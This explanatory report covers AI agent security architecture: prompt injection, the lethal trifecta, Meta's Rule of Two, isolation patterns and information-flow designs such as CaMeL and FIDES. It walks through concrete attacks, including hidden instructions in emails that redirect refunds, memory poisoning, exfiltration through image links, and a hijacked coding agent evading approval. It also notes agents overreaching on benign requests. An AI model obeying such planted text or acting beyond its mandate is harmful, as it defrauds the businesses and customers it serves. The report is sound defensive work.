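# How architecture and infrastructure decisions shape the security of AI systems

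## What architecture and security posture mean for an AI system

An AI system is a trained model together with the software around it: the tools it can use, the records it can see, the passwords and keys it uses, its network connections, and the infrastructure that builds it and serves it to users. The system's architecture is the set of lasting decisions about its parts, how they connect, and what each may do. Its security posture is how exposed it is to attack and how well it can prevent, limit and detect attacks. Many people who work on AI security think that architecture largely determines posture, and that better training of the model only partly makes up for a weak design.

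Most of the worry concerns agents. In an agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, usually in a loop: the model picks an action, software performs it, the result goes back to the model, and the model picks again. The edges of the term are loose, as the Frontier Model Forum, in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, concedes. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

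### The parts of a deployed agent

Suppose a shop puts an agent in charge of its customer-service inbox. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies.

The model at the centre of the shop's agent only turns text into text, and cannot touch an order or a bank account. The harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the prompt (the text that the model receives), runs the tools and enforces limits. A tool is a function that the agent can call, and this agent has one each for finding an order, paying a refund and sending an email. When the model produces text requesting a refund, the harness reads it and calls the payment service. Because the request and the action are separate steps, the shop can add code between them to refuse the request.

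The harness also controls what the model receives as input. It may fetch documents, such as the returns policy or old tickets, and add them to the prompt, and it may keep a memory. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) separates short-term memory, which has to fit in the limited amount of text a model can process at once, from long-term stores that last across sessions. An attacker can pad a conversation with harmless chatter until the shop's safety rules drop out of short-term memory, and a false record in the long-term store can mislead the agent weeks later.

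The system also includes parts found in any software system. Credentials are the keys that identify a caller to the order database and the payment service. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running program can read, change or contact, which matters once the agent opens attachments or runs code. The network determines which outside machines the agent can reach, and security practitioners care most about egress, the traffic that leaves. The build and serving pipeline is the chain of data, code, packages, model files and servers that produces the model and delivers it to users. A larger shop might use a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide the work and pass messages to one another.

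Wibowo and Polyzos treat every component of an agent as adding both capability and exposure. That seems right, and it is why advice to remove the risky part is rarely useful. If a shop bought an agent to issue refunds, for example, taking away its ability to issue them would defeat the purpose of having it.

### Measuring exposure

The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an attacker can put data in, take data out, or trigger an action. The idea comes from Microsoft. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, advised installing only the features of a product that people need, so that less code lies open to attacks nobody has thought of yet. Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, then turned the advice into a measure with three dimensions:

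- targets and enablers, meaning the programs and data an attacker wants to control or can use along the way
- channels and protocols, meaning the routes in and the rules for using them
- access rights, meaning who may do what to each resource

In their worked example, Howard and colleagues score a running copy of Windows on 20 features, such as open network sockets, active services and guest accounts. Each instance of a feature gets a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default, plus 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so the same program can contribute 0.4 or 2.1 depending on its configuration. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 out of the box and 395.4 after an administrator had worked through Microsoft's security checklist, which involved disabling services, deleting accounts and tightening access lists.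 The score for Windows 2000 fell less, from 342.2 to 305.1. Howard and colleagues add that the Code Red worm did not affect machines in the locked-down state. Many of the Windows 2000 users it did hit, including one of the three authors, did not know they were running a web server, which Microsoft had shipped switched on.

This is suggestive, though the link between scores and real attacks rests on anecdote, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the total adds up things with different units. They say it supports comparisons between versions or configurations of one system facing the same threats, but that comparing Windows with Linux this way "would be a big mistake". Later work on the measure counted a program's entry and exit points and accounted for the damage an attacker could do and the effort it would take. For the shop, a bare count of tools is of little use because it treats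 a refund tool with a £20 cap the same as one with no cap.

A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different levels of trust. The shop's agent has trust boundaries where email arrives, where the harness calls the payment service, and wherever a supplier's code enters the pipeline. Wibowo and Polyzos would add every memory store, because what the agent saved there earlier may have come from a stranger.

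### Eight principles from 1975

Much of the advice now given to builders of agents is fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, were writing about machines that many people shared. Nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, they observed, so they offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. Normal use never exercises the improper paths, so only inspection finds them.
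- Fail-safe defaults: start from no access and grant what someone can justify. Mistakes then tend to show up as refusals, which people notice.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority.
- Open design: rely on secret keys, never on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys. The agent could propose a large refund and an employee approve it.
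- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the access that the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery between users as possible, because anything shared can carry information from one to another. A single memory for all customers is a plain violation.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy to use correctly, or people will make errors with it.

Saltzer and Schroeder meant these as warnings, not absolute rules. A designer who finds a violation should look at the design again. The shop wants confinement for its agent, which reads order histories and writes to strangers. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information.

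Complete mediation requires a system to check each request for authority, so the system must know who made the request. Saltzer and Schroeder say this takes a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. No such way currently exists for requests that pass through a language model.

### Why a language model changes the problem

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database code into a web form and a carelessly written site runs it. Parameterised queries solved that problem by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same solution for prompt injection. A language model receives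 a single run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process separates instructions from the material to work on.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the system reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a message to a shop might contain a question about a late parcel and, in white letters on a white background, an instruction for the shop's AI agent to refund a different order.

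Builders can put markers around the email and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. This helps somewhat, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that such markers, role labels and written warnings are not a hard security boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation of instructions from data for single exchanges and offers a way to measure it without access to a model's internals. The tester puts an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A good model follows it in the first case and ignores it in the second. *ASIDE* (2025), an attempt to build the separation into the model itself, uses this test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. A high score shows a strong tendency to separate the two, which is useful, but it doesn't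 guarantee that the model will do so when an attacker chooses the wording.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that a model cannot be guaranteed to ignore planted instructions if it turns all its input into one shared numerical representation and has no enforced separation between control and data. It argues that nobody can reliably tell from the shared representation where a piece of text came from, that untrusted text enters the same computation that steers the model's behaviour, and that training covers finitely many examples while an attacker can phrase one instruction in infinitely many ways. If the proof holds, it rules out perfect prevention in models of that kind, but it doesn't give a failure rate. A model that obeyed one planted instruction in a million would fit the theorem as well as a model that obeyed half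 of them, though the first would be far safer to use.

Separating instructions from data would not be enough, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), because hostile data can do harm without containing any instruction. An email with the wrong order number may lead the agent to refund the wrong order. David C prefers to describe the problem as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C regards a language model as inherently confusable and so would have builders limit what the model can do, which is the starting point for designs that resist injection.

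### Who attacks, and what happens when nobody does

A threat model defines what is to be protected, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Studies of agents assume quite different attackers, and a result about one attacker may not carry over to another.

A malicious user attacks a system through the access it gives to ordinary users. In the shop, this could be a customer who writes in under their own name and tries to talk the agent into a refund they aren't entitled to. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described the possibility that an intruder is an otherwise legitimate user as the biggest complication in shared systems.

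A third-party attacker never deals with the agent directly, but plants text where the agent will read it while serving someone honest, such as in a product review or a newsletter that a customer forwards with a complaint. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, because the customer is genuine. With an email agent, this case overlaps with the fraudulent customer's, because each message is both a request from its sender and untrusted content. The important difference is that a fraudulent customer oversteps their own authority, while a third-party attacker uses the shop's or another customer's.

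An attacker may also tamper with a component, such as a software package, a model file, or a tool that looks up courier tracking numbers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool poses two threats, because it can run malicious code and its output goes straight into the model's prompt. Memory poisoning can look like tampering, but the attacker often doesn't need access to the memory store. If the agent saves what it reads, the attacker can poison its memory by sending an ordinary email.

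Finally, the agent may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. If it is told to clear the backlog of complaints, it might refund every customer whose parcel is a day late. The Forum's overview lists the misreading of benign requests among the risks of agents, and suggests that the same layers of control may help. A cap on refunds applies whatever the reason for the refund, but a filter for planted instructions wouldn't help here because there are none to find.

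### Decisions that come early

Before deploying the email agent, its builders must decide how many agents to use, which tools they get, whose credentials they use, what they can reach on the network and what they remember. Some of these choices are much harder to undo than others. The ranking here is based on reasoning about what comes to depend on each choice, since nobody has measured how hard each one is to undo for agents.

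Credentials seem the hardest to change later. The quick option is to give the agent one account with full rights over all orders and refunds, while the careful one is to give it a separate, narrow permission for each customer it is serving. Switching to separate permissions later means changing every tool, the order database and the payment service to carry and check a customer's identity. Switching also doesn't improve the old logs. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that holds authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability, so every action the agent took through the shared account belongs to the same principal.

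An agent's memory is harder to clean than to switch on. If the builders did not record where each entry came from, nobody can later pick out the ones an attacker wrote. Wibowo and Polyzos explain why deletion is also difficult. The databases that many agents use for memory first mark an entry as deleted and remove it only in a later, resource-intensive step. If the shop has trained the model on customers' messages, the data is also in the model's weights.

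Splitting one agent into several requires a rewrite, since someone must decide which tools each agent holds and what messages the agents may exchange. Tools and network access are easier to change. Removing a tool or blocking outside traffic takes a line of configuration, at least until staff or other software come to rely on that access. A broad tool, such as one that runs any database query, is harder to restrict than a narrow one because nobody knows in advance which uses a restriction will break.

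The history of SQL injection gives some support for addressing security early. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had dealt with the risk, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. This is only one example, and research comparing early and late fixes should be judged on its own data.

### The causal claim

The claim is that decisions about these parts, often early ones, determine what an attacker can reach and what a successful attack can do. The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the second part with an example, not a measurement: an injection that does little in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions could leak data from an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials. If the claim is true, two organizations running the same model with different architectures should fare differently under the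 same attacks. Otherwise, differences in security should come mostly from the model or from how careful the builders are in general.

Each kind of evidence bears on this differently.

- Formal argument can show that a design blocks a class of attack, given its assumptions. An example is information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks actions that would break the rules about those labels. Whether a real system meets the assumptions is a separate matter.
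- Controlled experiments come closest to testing cause. The experimenter keeps the model fixed, changes the structure, and compares the attack success rate (the share of test attacks that reach their goal) and the utility (the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes). The result holds for the attacks somebody thought to try.
- Studies of deployed agents and pipelines can show how common weak designs are, but seldom what would have happened under a stronger one.
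- Incident reports prove that a path existed and that someone or something took it. They cover only the failures that people noticed and chose to disclose, so they cannot give a rate.
- Research on design review, the security examination of a system's planned structure before the code is finished, could show whether looking early changes what people build, and whether that leads to less harm.

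## Which combinations of access make an attack possible

An attacker can steal data through indirect prompt injection only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to private information, and one of the model's tools can send that information to the attacker. If any of these conditions is missing, the theft fails, even if the model readily follows planted instructions. Builders can therefore check a diagram of the system for this combination before anyone launches an attack.

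Security engineers call this source-sink analysis, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies it to agents. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the shop whose agent answers customer email, every incoming message is a source, and the tools that send email and pay refunds are sinks. A thief who wants another customer's home address needs the agent to read the thief's email, look up the other customer's order and send a reply. Stealing money takes only an email and the refund tool, and no private data has to leave the shop.

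### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the data-theft path its best-known name. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent three things together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

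A tool that loads images from the web counts as external communication, because the web address it requests can contain stolen text. A link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way. Sometimes a single tool supplies all three ingredients. GitHub's official connector for agents could read private code, read public issues that anyone can file, and publish changes that exposed the private code to the attacker.

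Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers found this vulnerability between 2023 and 2025. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could be sent to an attacker. This supports the argument that the vulnerability depends on the combination of access, since the fix works even if the model is as easy to fool as before. But vendors can only fix their own products, so people who combine tools from different suppliers have to avoid the trifecta themselves.

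Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses developers instead. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three without restarting with an empty context, it must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. The rule is modelled on a 2019 guideline for the Chrome browser, under which code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

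Meta's Rule of Two covers more than data theft. Refund fraud at the shop doesn't fit the trifecta, because no private data gets out. But it breaks the Rule of Two, since the agent reads the email (A), can access the payment service (B) and can issue the refund (C). In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) concedes that the trifecta misses such attacks and praises Meta for including them.

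Willison also objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter, as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

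With Ayzenberg's reply, the rule holds, but it now depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. If the term covers every system where an attacker could do serious harm, then any agent able to do serious harm has both B and C, and the rule amounts to forbidding such an agent to read untrusted input unsupervised. A builder who took B to mean only personal data would overlook the refund tool.

Meta describes three versions of an email assistant, each with one kind of access restricted. To limit untrusted input, the first reads only messages from trusted senders. To protect sensitive data, the second runs in a test environment that contains none. To limit outgoing messages, the third can write only to trusted recipients, or sends a draft only after a person has checked it. Allowing only trusted recipients stops data from reaching anyone else, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant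 email a colleague and ask them to approve a security-sensitive request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives this example in arguing that even internal email needs review.

### Counting paths in the shop

Splitting an agent changes the number of paths an attack can take. Suppose the shop's agent reads four kinds of untrusted input: customer emails, attachments, product reviews and couriers' tracking pages. Suppose it also has six tools that could do harm: paying refunds, sending emails, cancelling orders, changing delivery addresses, issuing vouchers and editing customer records. If one model reads every input and holds every tool, any input could trigger any tool, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 paths.

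Now the builders split the work between two contexts. A context is the text a model processes when it chooses an action. One context receives emails and attachments and has three of the tools. The other receives reviews and tracking pages and has the other three. Each context has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of input and tool, so the total falls to 12.

The reduction can disappear if the two contexts exchange free text. An instruction hidden in a review can cause the second model to send the first a refund request, and the first cannot tell that the request originated with a stranger. Free text in that direction alone restores six pairs, for a total of 18, and free text in both directions restores all 24. A channel limited to an order number and a yes or no cannot carry a planted instruction, although a false yes could still mislead the recipient.

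How builders divide inputs and tools between contexts matters more than how many contexts they create. If all four inputs go to a context with no tools, and all six tools go to a context that never reads untrusted text, the number of input-tool pairs is 4 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0. The difficulty is then passing enough information between the contexts for the agent to do its job.

None of these totals measures risk. A count of pairs, like a count of tools, ignores how much harm each tool can do. It also ignores attacks that need two tools in sequence, such as looking up an address and then emailing it. An attacker needs only one path that works, so going from 24 pairs to 12 doesn't necessarily halve the risk.

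Even when such a path exists, the model may not follow it. OpenAI describes an attack email, reported by outside researchers, that worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) gives an example with skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. An attacker posing as a business partner emails the agent, asking it to use its email-sending skill to forward audit correspondence. The user has told the agent to handle whatever is needed, so the agent takes this as permission and sends the data to the attacker, even though neither skill involved is malicious. In a contrasting case with the same request and email, the agent refused.

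Automated counts can also miss part of the trifecta. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) checks combinations of skills against ten forbidden patterns, one of them named after the trifecta. That pattern covers only private data and external communication. It leaves out exposure to untrusted content because that depends on what the agent reads and is not a fixed property of a skill. The patterns overlap, so adding up the matches would count some combinations more than once.

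### Six patterns for keeping untrusted text away from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models, so they ask which useful agents people can build now. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Their six design patterns each give up different abilities to enforce this principle.

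In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the request and picks from a fixed list of actions, but never reads what the actions return. For example, a customer asks about an order, the model picks "send the tracking link", and ordinary software sends it. Instructions planted in the tracking page have no effect because the model doesn't read the page. The request can still push the model towards the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for whoever is asking. The model also can't do anything that depends on reading a result, such as explaining why a parcel is late.

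Plan-then-execute lets the model read results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. For example, an assistant told to send today's schedule to a boss called John Doe plans to read the calendar and then email John's address. A planted calendar entry can't add a step to that plan or redirect the message, but it can rewrite the body of the message. The agent also can't use one result to choose its next action, which rules out most troubleshooting. The pattern also depends on the request coming from someone trustworthy. At the shop, the request arrives inside a stranger's email, so a plan the model makes after reading that email offers no protection from the sender.

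Map-reduce is a design for processing many documents. A separate model with no tools reads each one and returns an answer too small to hold an instruction, such as yes or no. Software then combines the answers, or a model with tools does so once software has checked their format. If the job is to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, each model decides whether its one file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file onto the list, but they could also have done that with a real invoice, and the file can't affect what happens to the others. Because no model reads the documents side by side, the system would struggle with questions such as whether two contracts contradict each other.

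Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM (large language model) pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and controls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose the quarantined model finds an email address in a message. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores the address under a label. The privileged model can request an email to that label without seeing the address, which the orchestrator fills in when it makes the call. Planted instructions therefore never reach the model that chooses the actions. The attacker may still control the stored address, so the email can go to the wrong person. The privileged model also can't base its plans on text it can't read, so such an agent couldn't follow the setup instructions on a web page.

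With code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted data comes in. The program calls tools, and it calls models without tools to process text. CaMeL, a system that also tracks where data came from, works this way. Because a program can contain loops and conditions, it can handle more than a fixed list of steps can. Injected text can't add a tool call to the program, but it can still change the contents of an email the program sends. This approach also can't handle tasks that nobody could write down as a procedure in advance.

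Context minimisation defends against attacks in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, software deletes the customer's message, including the persuasive text, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. The customer can still influence the query, and anything the model copies into it may survive the deletion. The answer also can't address details the model left out of the query.

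### What survives in the ten case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues try out the patterns on ten hypothetical applications and comment on the usefulness and security of most designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, Hirschberg (2026) looks at the most constrained design with a security assessment for each application, and claims that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues themselves concede a surviving weakness in eight of the ten. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells monitoring for agents already in operation and so benefits commercially from gaps in the patterns.

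| Application | Design assessed | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Dual LLM with map-reduce | Get a malicious file moved or copied to the wrong place |
| Database assistant | Sandbox for generated code | Explore the sandbox and extract data through the analysis |
| Email and calendar assistant | Dual LLM | Tamper with a drafted reply, for example by hiding data in it |
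| Customer-service chatbot | Action-selector | Disguise a prompt so that it matches a permitted request |
| Booking assistant | Agent limited to the user's own access rights | Plant instructions in calendar events or hotel descriptions |
| Product recommender | Map-reduce | Write a review that fits every favourable category |
| CV screening | Map-reduce, with dual LLM for summaries | Boost a CV's ranking or overstate experience |
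| Medicine leaflet chatbot | Context minimisation | Make it leave out relevant passages, such as warnings |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | Fixed form for symptoms | Nothing by way of instructions in the summary |
| Coding assistant | Dual LLM with strict formatting | Get an instruction through the formatting, which is unlikely |

The count of eight admissions is accurate, but two of them provide little evidence about the patterns. The design assessed for the booking assistant uses none of the six patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues then propose a dual LLM or code-then-execute version but don't assess its security, as Hirschberg acknowledges. For the customer-service chatbot, they add that every request on the permitted list is presumably safe to carry out, which Hirschberg leaves out. The database row describes a sandbox, which isn't one of the patterns either, but the plan-then-execute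 version in that case also remains open to attack through the user's input.

The count could be higher on a stricter reading. Hirschberg treats the last two rows as closed, although an "unlikely" attack is still possible. The diagnosis form leaves no room for instructions, but a patient can still enter a false symptom, which is probably a surviving weakness if a CV that overstates someone's experience is one.

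The remaining attacks differ greatly in severity. A planted review that fits every category achieves no more than a glowing review would, but hiding data in a reply to the attacker is the theft that the design was supposed to prevent. Hirschberg says these attacks remain because the patterns fix which tool the agent calls but not the values it passes, such as the recipient or the file path. This is true of the email assistant but not of all six patterns, because a map-reduce design that returns only yes or no also restricts the values.

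### Agents that need all three kinds of access

One objection to restricting these combinations is that people want agents because they can read private files, take in outside material and act on both. A security vendor's sponsored article in SC Media makes this argument and describes pilot projects that failed because the agents were too constrained, though it gives no figures. It adds that none of the mainstream harnesses, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted the dual LLM pattern or CaMeL. Meta also concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some uses people want, such as background jobs where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

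Builders can sometimes split a task so that no part of it has all the access an attack needs. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the web without private data, then gives up outside communication before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the web is still in the context and may contain instructions. *Twin Agent* (2026) separates an agent that explores untrusted material from one that acts, and lets the explorer send only compact hints. As in the shop example, the channel between them is still a risk, and a larger hint budget makes the system more useful but less secure. The design did well in the paper's own tests but comes with no formal guarantee.

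Human approval leaves all three kinds of access in place but has a person check actions before they run. It works best when the person can understand what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that non-experts may face a stream of commands they don't understand, that tired people approve things without reading them, and that even a careful reader will miss data hidden in non-printing characters. A hijacked coding agent can also avoid the approval step by mentioning a malicious package in the code and waiting for the user to install it, instead of downloading it itself.

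Companies also face commercial pressure to interrupt users less. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude Code stops less often to ask for permission. Asking rarely, and about specific actions, may be a better use of people's attention. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT checks whether a link would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. If it would, ChatGPT either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

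Limiting what the agent's tools can do seems the most promising option for the shop. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker whose employer expects some customers to lie and so uses software to limit refunds. A login alone doesn't set such limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing what its holder is authorised to do there. The SC Media article suggests "sealed tools", in which a separate program holds the credential, makes each call in a fixed format and contacts only approved addresses. The agent chooses only the tool and a few values.

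The shop could build a refund tool that accepts only orders belonging to the verified sender, pays only to the original card and refunds at most £20 at a time. The agent would still have all three of Meta's properties, but a stranger who planted instructions in a review would have no way to collect the money. A dishonest customer could still persuade the agent to refund £20 they aren't owed, as they could with a human employee. The shop would also want a daily limit, since 500 wrongful refunds would cost £10,000.

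Sending email is harder to restrict, because the agent has to write to strangers in free text. Hirschberg observes that checking the values in a call can confirm that a recipient's address is well formed but not that it is the right one. For that, the tool would need data showing whether the address came from the shop's own records or from the attacker's email, and none of the six patterns requires the system to keep that data.

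## Designs that track where data came from

To avoid sending a refund to the wrong account, a shop's software has to track whether the account number came from the shop's own records or from a stranger's email. Information-flow control records the source in labels that stay attached to data as programs copy and combine it, and software checks these labels before any consequential action. The labels are not part of the text, so an attacker who writes the whole email still can't change its label.

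### Labels and how they combine

The standard way to arrange the labels comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice orders labels from less to more restrictive. For any two labels, it contains a join, the least restrictive label that covers both. Data may move towards more restrictive labels but not back, and when a program combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels.

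*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that track data with two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a value. If users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label lists who could have written a value. If the same two lists named writers instead of readers, the label on the combined text would include all four users, because any of them could have influenced it. The simplest labels have only two levels, public or secret for confidentiality and trusted or untrusted for integrity.

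Suppose the shop's agent drafts a reply using Anna's order, which only Anna and the staff may read, and Ben's order, which only Ben and the staff may read. Because the draft uses both orders, its label allows only the staff to read it. A check on that label would stop the agent from sending the draft to either customer, regardless of why it combined the orders.

Labelling is harder with language models because nobody can trace precisely which inputs affect which output, as software can in an ordinary program. Costa and colleagues therefore give each model output the join of the labels of everything the model has read. This is safe but restrictive, because one untrusted email in the conversation makes every later action untrusted. An agent that reads its mail before acting could do very little, so the main designs keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

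### One refund traced through CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025). The design combines the dual LLM pattern with labels on data.

Suppose a customer paid by bank transfer, and an employee tells the agent to refund order 4417 to the account number in the customer's email. At the bottom of the email, the customer has pasted a message from someone posing as the courier. That message contains a hidden instruction to report a thief's account number instead.

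The planning model sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
email   = find_email(order=4417)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account number does the customer give?", email)
amount  = get_order(4417).total
pay_refund(order=4417, account=account, amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

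1. It fetches the email and stores it with two labels, one for its source (an outside email) and one for who may read it.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The hidden instruction works, and the model returns the thief's account number. The interpreter stores the number and records that it derives from the email.
3. It looks up the amount and records that this came from the order database.
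4. Before calling the refund tool, it runs the shop's policy for that tool. The policy allows an account number only from the order database or from the employee. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the call and no money moves.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a CaMeL policy as a Python function that takes the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. No language model takes part in the decision.

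If the shop had separated the two models but written no policy, it would have paid the thief, because the program already contained the one call the thief needed. Debenedetti and colleagues added labels and policies to the dual LLM pattern to close this gap.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) helps show how much protection each part provides. It sorts 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated tasks and injections. In 97 pairings, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, so separation alone should defeat it. In the other 47, as with the refund, the plan may already contain everything the attacker needs. These proportions describe the attacks the benchmark's designers wrote, and real attackers would presumably concentrate on the second kind once the first stopped working.

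The policy would also have refused the customer's real account number, because that number came from the same email and a label records only where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The shop would have to take account numbers from its own records, or have the employee read the email and type the number in. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, switching on its policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed.

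### How FIDES differs

FIDES, a design from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. After each tool call, software compares the result's label with the label of the conversation so far. If the result's label is more restrictive, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The software can do this field by field, so the model might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its text.

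The planning model in FIDES can use a variable without reading it or have a quarantined model answer a question about it, as in the dual LLM pattern. It can also read the variable directly, which that pattern doesn't allow. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policies restrict what the agent may do from then on. This lets a FIDES agent respond to things that a CaMeL planner would have had to anticipate, as long as the policies still permit the response.

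In the refund case, the planning model would see a placeholder for the email's text, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and pass the resulting variable to the refund tool. The software checks the labels just before the call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- Information may leave through a channel only if everyone who receives it is allowed to read it.

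The first policy stops the refund. But Costa and colleagues also discuss a looser rule that requires the decision to call a tool to be trusted, but not the arguments. That rule would allow the refund to the thief's account, because the employee's request led the model to call the refund tool and the email only supplied the account number. The labels are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the policy. A separate rule for each argument seems sensible. For a messaging tool, for example, they suggest requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

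FIDES can also label a value by how much information it can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds less than a choice from a fixed list, which holds less than free text. A builder can let a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email influence an action, on the grounds that the attacker controls only one bit. This works well for a question such as whether an email proposes a meeting, but it is risky for whether a customer deserves a refund, because a fraudster who controls that one bit can get the money.

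### The guarantee and its assumptions

CaMeL is designed so that outside text cannot add tool calls to the plan and no call runs if it violates a policy. Neither protection depends on the quarantined model resisting the attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified agent with two models and labelled data, which is strong formal support for the importance of architecture. The interpreter labels the user's notes private and an incoming email public, and the proof that the notes don't leak holds for every possible behaviour of the quarantined model. Under the paper's assumptions, training that model better would therefore not strengthen the guarantee.

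The same analysis found that refusals can leak private information. If an attacker can see a refused request and its arguments, and the quarantined model's answer depended on the private notes, the attacker learns something about the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. The shop should therefore keep the contents of blocked calls out of any error message that reaches a customer.

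The first assumption is that the user is trusted, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists a trusted request among the conditions for CaMeL to work. A request typed by an employee meets this condition, but one inside a stranger's email doesn't, as with plan-then-execute. If an agent handles an inbox unattended, its builders would have to write the plan or the standing request themselves and treat every email as data.

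The second assumption is that the policies and labels are right. *SoK* warns that flows that are each permitted may still do harm in combination. Developers also need a way to assign labels. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. For their tests on AgentDojo, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This works for a controlled experiment, but a business deploying an agent can't see the attacks in advance.

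The third assumption is that the interpreter is correct, and Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's. One was that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the value trusted. If the refund program had built a payment reference this way, the account number could have lost its label before the policy check.

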